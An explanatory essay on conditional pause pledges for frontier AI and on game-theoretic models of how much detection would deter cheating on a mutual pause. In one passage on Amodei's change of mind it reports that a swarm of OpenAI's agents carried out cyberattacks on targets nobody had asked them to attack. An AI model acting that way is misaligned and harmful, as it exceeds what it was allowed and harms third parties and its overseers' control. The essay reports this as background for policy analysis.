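# Conditional pause pledges and whether mutual restraint on frontier AI can be verified

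## What the pledges say and what they leave open

A conditional pause pledge is a promise to stop or slow the most advanced AI work if named others do so too. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published one on June 4, 2026. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that if there were systems for checking on rivals, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company employees have written several related statements. Some set no condition, and at least one that is easily mistaken for a pause pledge contains no request for a pause.

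### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. Anthropic describes two kinds of labor in making a frontier model. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training, while researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The main step is the training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to make it better at its tasks. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run models. Most schemes for checking a pause start with compute because ideas are hard to count from outside a company and data centers are somewhat easier.

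The hard part of a mutual pause is verification, which means gaining grounded confidence that another party is keeping the agreement. Anthropic concedes that AI does badly even on the lower standard of detectability (roughly, whether a breach would leave a trace that outsiders could find). A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs are general-purpose, so a large order of chips doesn't show what the buyer will do with them. The temptation to cheat is also enormous, because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states can build verification for complex technologies, but they add that such regimes took decades and that AI developers don't have that long.

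Developers therefore fear stopping first. A company that pauses alone still pays for its data centers, while its customers and investors can move to a rival that kept working. Anthropic grants that a company could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because the main effect would be a new front-runner. The prospect of recursive self-improvement, the essay's main subject, makes this fear worse. If AI systems designed and built their own successors with little human work, the speed of progress would depend mostly on how much compute a developer has, and a few months of secret work could put it much more than a few months ahead.

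### Earlier promises and petitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. This condition is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's, because OpenAI would stop when another developer was about to succeed, without requiring anyone else to stop.

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published in 2023 called for an unconditional pause. The signatories, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The institute kept the request narrow. It did not seek to ban AI research in general or recall products already on the market, and the pause would have affected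 only a very small pool of developers. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but offered no method of verifying it.

Two years later, in 2025, the institute instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the call had more than 50,000 signatures. Like the earlier text, it doesn't provide for an inspector. It does include a rule for lifting the ban, which is rare in this literature. The rule requires broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

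*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, would have lab employees make the pledge instead of companies. Each signer would agree to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed the same statement. The proposal leaves K and N to be set by a survey of lab employees and suggests including seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could walk away by taking a sabbatical, joining an unauthorized walkout, or coming to work but doing only safety work. A website would keep their names secret and publish only a tally for each unnamed lab until every tally reached N.

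The plan's difficulties resemble those of organizing a union. Signers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers at Chinese labs might face worse than dismissal. The author also knows of no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab without alerting the lab. The plan is far from ready, but unlike Anthropic's sentence, it specifies a countable event that would trigger everyone to act at once.

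### What Anthropic's sentence commits it to

Read closely, the pledge commits Anthropic to little. "We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behavior. It applies only once verification systems exist, and they do not yet, though Anthropic said it would do research toward them. The other developers "at or near the frontier" would also have to slow or stop, and Anthropic published no list of them. Elsewhere in the essay, Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause needs multiple well-resourced labs, in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions. If a pause leaves out labs that are close behind, they become the frontier before it ends. One reader who replied to the walkout proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would fail without people from xAI.

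Even if every rival copied the sentence word for word, the pledges could still fail to start a pause. Suppose seven companies each sincerely promise to stop if the other six stop. They would keep their promises if they all stopped, but also if they all carried on forever, because nobody's condition would have been met. Of the 128 possible combinations of stopping and continuing, the promises exclude only the seven in which six companies have stopped and one has not. Something outside the pledges has to start the pause, such as a date, a signature count or a government order.

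Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of these themselves.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without halting development. The signatories asked for the means to do this later, not for a slowdown now. They argue that society may need the option of gaining time, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

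The statement carries weight because of who signed it. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Some added personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the idea works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which at least begins to address the problem of seven companies waiting for one another.

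*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on September 12. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favorably within days. Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense when it appeared, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He has since changed his mind about slowing down because AI began to speed up its own development from about the summer of 2026, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on making AI systems behave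 as intended.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

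*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) relays the argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei would like to slow down by a year or two, which the lead may not allow. If it is only a few months of research, the rest of the time has to come from the global step, where he hedges most, or from holding China back in other ways. Bauschard's more basic complaint is that nobody has said what the United States is supposed to be leading in. It could have the better model while China has more robots and more factories using AI. Without an agreed measure, nobody can tell when the lead has been used up.

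At the end of November, Amodei ruled out a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". This is also a pledge, and on paper it is stronger than the June sentence because it doesn't require rivals to do anything. However, it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, and only Anthropic can say whether that has changed.

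Most of Part 2 concerns legislation, which Amodei would base on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit is the most concrete idea in any of these texts. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own.

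A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei supports a pause on frontier development only if it includes a verifiable global freeze with China, and that he warns against the US delaying alone. This is fairly consistent with "infeasible", if that word describes today's chances of such a freeze, but less so with "undesirable". The condition is also more specific than it was in June, when Anthropic referred to other developers without naming a country.

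### The parts of a pledge

A company can be held to a pause pledge only if the pledge specifies who must join, what must stop, what triggers the pause, who judges compliance, and how the pause ends.

| Text | Who must join | What stops | Trigger | Judge | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI labs | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Immediate | Blank | After six months or more |
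| Superintelligence call, 2025 | Blank | Development of superintelligence | Blank | Blank | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Walkout proposal, May 2026 | N employees at each of seven labs | The signers' own work on capabilities | N signatures at every lab | A website counts signatures; nobody checks the stoppage | After K months or more |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Verification exists and the others act | Blank | Blank |
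| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Blank, but international | Nothing yet | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies in democracies, then other governments | Unchecked speed; no halt | Blank | Embedded evaluators | Blank |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier companies, by law | Use of a new model to improve its successors | Each significantly stronger model | Government agency, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | After 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |

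The text with the most complete row in the table would stop the least. Nobody who proposed an actual halt named anyone to check that it was happening. This is partly because a petition is written to gather signatures and isn't a treaty. But the 2023 letter and Anthropic's June essay both make verifiability a requirement without naming a judge.

How hard a pledge is to verify also depends on what it restricts. If it bans training runs above a set size, an inspector can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a company has complied. A pledge to slow down is easier to agree to but quite possibly harder to verify. It requires an agreed measure of speed and an estimate of how fast the company would otherwise have gone, which the company knows far more about than any inspector does.

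### Four positions

Some people want the halt first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race, and then as slowly as the US can manage without losing. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. In his group's modeling, the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Unlike Anthropic's June pledge, his plan has one side stop before verification exists, in the hope that stopping helps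 to bring it about. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants a stop. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 to reflect a much smaller slowdown.

Amodei and many of the July signatories would pace development now and build verification in the meantime. They think flat-out development is reckless, and that waiting for a treaty would mean continuing it until there is one. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the American lead is better measured by AI compute, of which the US has about nine times as much as China, than by a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, compute can supply both researchers and experiments,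 so pacing may slow the US little or not at all overall. He notes that this could fail if China pools its compute while American companies cannot, if export controls on chips break down, or if the US loses its lead by accident. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of Amodei's legislation but doubts its premise that good engineering and moderate caution make the risk acceptable. If that premise is wrong, slowing the race would not change the outcome.

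Others would keep the lead and sign nothing because they expect rivals to cheat. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. An analyst named Enderle told SiliconANGLE that without an ironclad verification regime and China's cooperation, competing nations would simply ignore a pause, and that scattered computing is far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Chris McGuire, who led US policy toward China on AI in President Biden's National Security Council, is less absolute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026), he judges a deal extremely unlikely today but lists steps that could make one more likely. Anthropic partly agrees with those who would keep the lead, having argued that democracies must lead in AI development. In its June essay, it also accepts the critics' main factual point, that training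 runs are easy to hide, but it disagrees with them about whether that can change soon enough to matter.

The last group thinks the pledges mostly serve the interests of those who make them. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week before the June essay, at a valuation of $965 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people questioned the timing. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a center at Fudan University in China, also pointed out the coincidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", that is, of wanting rules that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge.

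Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most careful version of this case. Karpf thinks Amodei's worry is sincere but comes second to the business: all three of his steps benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who work inside banks, but they are there because the government requires it and can punish banks that resist. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. If he is right, the September plan does fill the judge's column, but with people whose access can be withdrawn by the company they are judging.

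## How much detection is enough to deter cheating

An agreement needs detection only if somebody would gain by cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how large that gain might be for two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI, and how much detection would cancel it. Gan uses game theory to model the pause, with each country choosing a move and receiving a payoff that depends on both moves. The numbers are invented, but they are simple enough that readers can follow the argument with a calculator.

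### Two games that look alike

Each country either pauses or secretly advances. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both advance, they race and each gets 1.0. If only one advances, it achieves a breakout worth 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. In a catastrophe, a country loses the value of both survival and control but still bears its costs. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2)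 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances. A race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 to each, and being left behind is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same comparison that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to companies. Each side gets more by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6), so both advance and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause if the other side pauses doesn't help, because once the rival has paused, a side gains 0.7 by breaking its promise, and both sides know this in advance.

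Suppose that one country advancing alone is as dangerous as two, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20. Gan doesn't consider this case, but the same formulas give 2.2 for the country that breaks out and 0.4 for the one left behind.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A advances | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each country now does best to pause if its rival pauses, but still does best to advance if its rival advances. Two countries that expect each other to pause therefore have no reason to cheat and don't need inspections to deter them. But they can also stay stuck in a race simply because neither is confident that the other will pause, like the seven companies that each wait for the other six. With these payoffs, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds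 likely to do the same, and a public conditional promise with a start date could plausibly raise its confidence to that level.

The game switches from one to the other when a lone breakout carries about a 34 percent risk of catastrophe. Two governments that want the same things but disagree about the danger could therefore be playing different games, and neither can easily tell which one the other is playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and its answer depends on the same two considerations. It measures the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 (winner takes all) and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent.

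AI executives' public statements don't settle which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both answers fit the assurance game, but they also fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race but would still cheat if they could do so undetected.

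Even in the assurance game, where firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, firms need to see each other stop, though they don't need anyone to catch cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this game, the race ends at a definite point if each firm sees at once when the other has stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, the firm that stops first falls too far behind before its rival finds out, and racing forever becomes self-enforcing, with disaster certain to come eventually. Somewhat faster news can even make things worse for a while, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

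### Deriving the detection requirement

Gan keeps the prisoner's dilemma and adds monitoring. The two countries agree on an intensity m, the average number of findings per month monitors would make if one country were cheating, and both pay for it up front. Once one country starts a breakout, the other has a response window of w months before responding no longer helps. If monitors make a finding within that window, the other country restarts its own program and the breakout becomes an ordinary race worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheating country gets 3.2.

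Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none comes in time is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan writes ξ for that last number, which measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperating. The condition for deterrence is then

m ≥ ξ/w

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319 findings per month to deter cheating, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, the monitors have a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. A chance this low is enough because successful cheating adds 0.7 to the payoff from cooperation, while getting caught subtracts 1.5 from it.

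The deal must also be at least as good for each country as racing. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Refusing the deal means racing for a payoff of 1.0, so a country accepts only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, which caps m at 0.0556. Since deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, w must be at least 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the window is shorter, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than accept the amount of monitoring required.

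### Whether anyone would act on a finding

The calculation assumes that a country that catches its rival cheating will restart its own program. In Gan's example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the country and waiting is worth 0.6. More generally, restarting is worthwhile when the control the country regains, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else it values. In the example, the weighted gain in control is 1.2, and the extra cost and risk total 0.8.

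The margin disappears if racing is dangerous enough. Gan's example uses a 40 percent risk for a race, but the scenario behind the rest of Gan's calibration implies about 80 percent. At 80 percent, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, while waiting is worth at least 0. A government that believed this would keep waiting even with proof of a breakout. Its rival could work that out, and then no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. Gan finds that under these risks an agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when safety research done during the pause has made a race survivable enough for the threat to race to be believable. It stops holding at month 10.4.

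If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 75 percent, the threat to punish cheating is credible from the first day, but cooperating is worth so little that the countries will pay for monitoring only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 at half the price. In this model, a voluntary pause requires governments to fear catastrophe enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would let cheating go unpunished.

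### Why the window shrinks

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader's frontier. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap with its own research.

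During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because returns diminish, quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 therefore has twice the research capacity it had on the first day to close the same gap.

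| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window reaches 6.89 months and the payoff falls to 1.0, no better than racing. After that the countries would not renew the agreement, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed. This is what Gan means by saying that agreements have a clock. A fixed inspection standard also becomes inadequate as the pause continues. Monitors who take ten months to find a breakout are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

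Cooperation lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper. At half the price, it holds through month 31.8, when Gan's calculation stops applying. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and a breakout begun after that point could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Solving the same equation for a longer pause shows cooperation failing at about month 37. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign.

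Speed of response matters about as much. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. It also moves to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. The two sides could also commit to equal safety research and verify it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, raise the cooperative payoff to 2.6, shorten the critical window to 5.44 months and keep the agreement workable through month 25.5.

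### Rivals that are close together

In Gan's model, a pause is harder for equals, even though neither gives up a lead, because a lead gives a side time to respond.

| Situation | Window at the start (months) | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower relies more on its own research (diffusion supplies 41%) | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind with equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
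| Equal capability, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal capability, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 12.0 | 2.9 |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make that agreement viable, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months, which is shorter than the follower's catch-up time.

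If the two are level in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately, and the window as Gan first defines it is zero. The question then becomes how big a lead has to be before it decides anything. Suppose a lead of Δ months is decisive and research capacity grows at rate γ. At month d of the pause, the window is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

When capacity doubles every year, a lead that takes 12 months to build at the start takes 7.0 months to build a year later and 3.9 months two years later.

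Gan also calculates the minimum lead needed for an agreement to start if the follower gets nothing from diffusion. The leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In Gan's formula, that ratio would reduce the required lead to about three months, slightly less than most guesses about the American lead.

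Earlier models give different results for how the gap between leader and laggard affects a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only at some sizes of gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that between highly adversarial rivals the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in Gan's model a laggard that gets closer makes the pause harder to keep. Both findings could be right, because *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about how recklessly states behave without an agreement, while Gan asks whether an agreement would survive. A policy that narrows the gap might therefore reduce the risk from a race but also make a pause harder to keep.

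### Plan A as a test case

Gan wants to test Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for how the United States and China should handle the arrival of superintelligence. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan summarizes it, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two sides are supposed to manage without trusting each other. They would take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design or make them. They would trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centers the size of small cities. Nearly all the chips would then move to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. The project estimates that this would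 locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

A five-year pause is far too long by Gan's calculations. The pause in the main example lasts until month 18.9. It lasts until month 25.5 with matched safety research, and until about month 37 with monitoring at half the price, which is still short of the required 60 months.

But Gan's proof depends on the cheat's research capacity growing during the pause, and Plan A would try to stop the growth in compute behind it. If every new chip goes to an audited site, a secret program has only the missing 1.5 percent and whatever it can smuggle. If its research capacity stays constant, the window does too. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a hidden program of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, compared with Gan's 12 months.

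Raw computing power explains little of the difference. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, roughly the share that Plan A expects to miss. The rest comes from how much knowledge leaks to the cheat, whether its stock of chips grows, and what counts as winning. Gan's follower only has to catch up with a paused leader. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top-expert milestone first, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges this and says the game describes a world where a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only the final outcome counts, the follower's breakout isn't worth attempting and the clock may not matter much.

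Plan A also has a longer-term limit, because chips and algorithms improve every year. According to Astral Codex Ten, an academic-sized machine will eventually be able to train a dangerous model. Anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between countries that don't trust each other would no longer work.

### Deterrence is weaker than it sounds

At Gan's threshold, the monitors catch 32 percent of breakouts in time and the other 68 percent succeed. The argument is that nobody will try, because a government can expect to gain no more from a breakout than from cooperating. This holds only if the rival government makes roughly the same calculation with roughly the same inputs. A government that values control more highly, or overestimates how well its secret program is hidden, will try and will probably succeed.

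A cautious government might want to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 5 percent. Gan gives the formula m ≥ ln(1/β)/w, where β is the chance the government will tolerate. For a 12-month window, the required values of m are as follows.

| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings per month | Cost to each country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
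| 5% | 0.250 | 6.74 | 1.5 |

Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 5 percent costs four and a half times what the agreement is worth to either side. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed about half the time. The 5 percent target would become affordable if the price of monitoring fell by 78 percent or the window were 54 months long. Gan counts only resources and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside.

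These figures depend heavily on the payoffs, which Gan chose without measuring them, acknowledging that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises the detection needed from 32 to 50 percent and moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to about month 11. The costs matter even more. Of the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating, 0.6 is money saved by not developing AI. Governments may well not see a pause as a saving, particularly with the data centers already built. With both costs set to zero, the detection needed rises to 59 percent and the critical window to almost 27 months, so the countries would never sign. The 32 percent figure therefore shows that deterrence can work with patchy detection, but it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much detection is needed.

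### What false alarms do

Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Real monitors make mistakes, and an innocent data center that draws more power than its owner reported could look a lot like a secret training run.

Here is an illustration with made-up rates. Take 1,000 years of countries being under a pause, and suppose that they cheat in 50 of them. Monitors raise an alarm in 32 percent of the cheating years, as at Gan's threshold, and in 10 percent of the honest ones. They raise 16 true alarms and 95 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given alarm is true is

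(0.05 × 0.32) / (0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14 percent

Under Gan's payoffs, a government that responds to such an alarm by restarting ends up in a race worth 1.0, whether or not the rival cheated. Waiting is worth 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it isn't, so restarting is better only if the alarm is at least 79 percent likely to be true. When that likelihood is 14 percent, a sensible government waits, and a cheat who expects it to wait has little to fear from detection. Unless monitors catch more cheats, reaching 79 percent would require them to raise false alarms in no more than about 0.45 percent of honest years.

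The less often countries cheat, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If countries cheat in 10 years out of 1,000, about 3 percent of alarms are true, and if they never cheat, none are.

A government could commit itself to restarting after every alarm, however weak, but false alarms would then end agreements that both sides were keeping. If each side faces a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over a year, the agreement has an 81 percent chance of lasting the year. That lowers the gain from cooperating from 1.5 to about 1.2 and raises the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout from 32 to 45 percent. The more natural remedy is to check again before acting, through a follow-up inspection or a second source of evidence. But checking uses up part of the response window, and in Gan's model a two-month delay shortened the agreement by eight months.

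### Where other models disagree

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more comfortable answer. Their subject is chips with built-in mechanisms for proving or limiting what they compute, and an appendix asks when an agreement based on such chips would be stable. They set the value of cooperating at 1 and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating then doesn't pay if

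U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, the agreement holds as long as a cheat's odds of winning stay below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could plausibly manage that, since it would keep the odds closer to even.

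If P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), cheating isn't worthwhile even for a side that is certain to win. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), but that doesn't follow from its own inequality. When U(W) is 1.5, 1 − 1/U(W) is one third, close to the 34 percent at which Gan's payoffs turn into an assurance game. The two models also give roughly similar limits on how well a cheat can do before deterrence fails. At Gan's threshold, a cheat gets full control 68 percent of the time and half control otherwise, or 84 percent on average. Without the assumed savings on development, the average drops to 70 percent.

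Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is fragile. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on the cheat's odds falls from 74 to 56 percent. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, but concede that most states would prefer defeat to extinction, which makes cheating more tempting than their formula implies.

They then compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips only report their activity. Each side learns of violations quickly, but both hold a large stock of unrestricted compute that they could turn to forbidden work overnight, the same stockpile that drives Gan's clock. In the second, the chips block forbidden work. This stops ordinary cheating, but if one side gets around the block, its rival is still restricted, and the cheater's odds may be better than under monitoring alone.

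*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a bleaker model, in which the prospect of a worse disaster deters nobody from deploying human-level AI. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of retaliation makes striking first less attractive, and the effect grows with how destructive the war would be. A race to human-level AI has no equivalent of retaliation. In the model, a player that waits also doesn't make the world any safer, so a disaster would harm those who wait and those who deploy equally, and its severity doesn't affect which they choose.

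Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. If the risk is low, the firms can't keep to a safe pace, however short the lag. If the risk is moderate, they can if the lag is short enough, much as Gan's countries need a long enough window. If the risk is high enough, they can at any lag, because a firm wouldn't gain from getting ahead of safety research even if its rival never found out.

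Much of the disagreement depends on whether one party's restraint reduces the danger. In *Strategic Preemption* it doesn't, but in Gan's game each country that pauses lowers the risk, from 40 to 20 to 10 percent, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. The assumption that one party's restraint helps seems more reasonable when only two programs are near the frontier than when several others are close behind. Gan's restart also works as a kind of second strike, but only while the response window is open.

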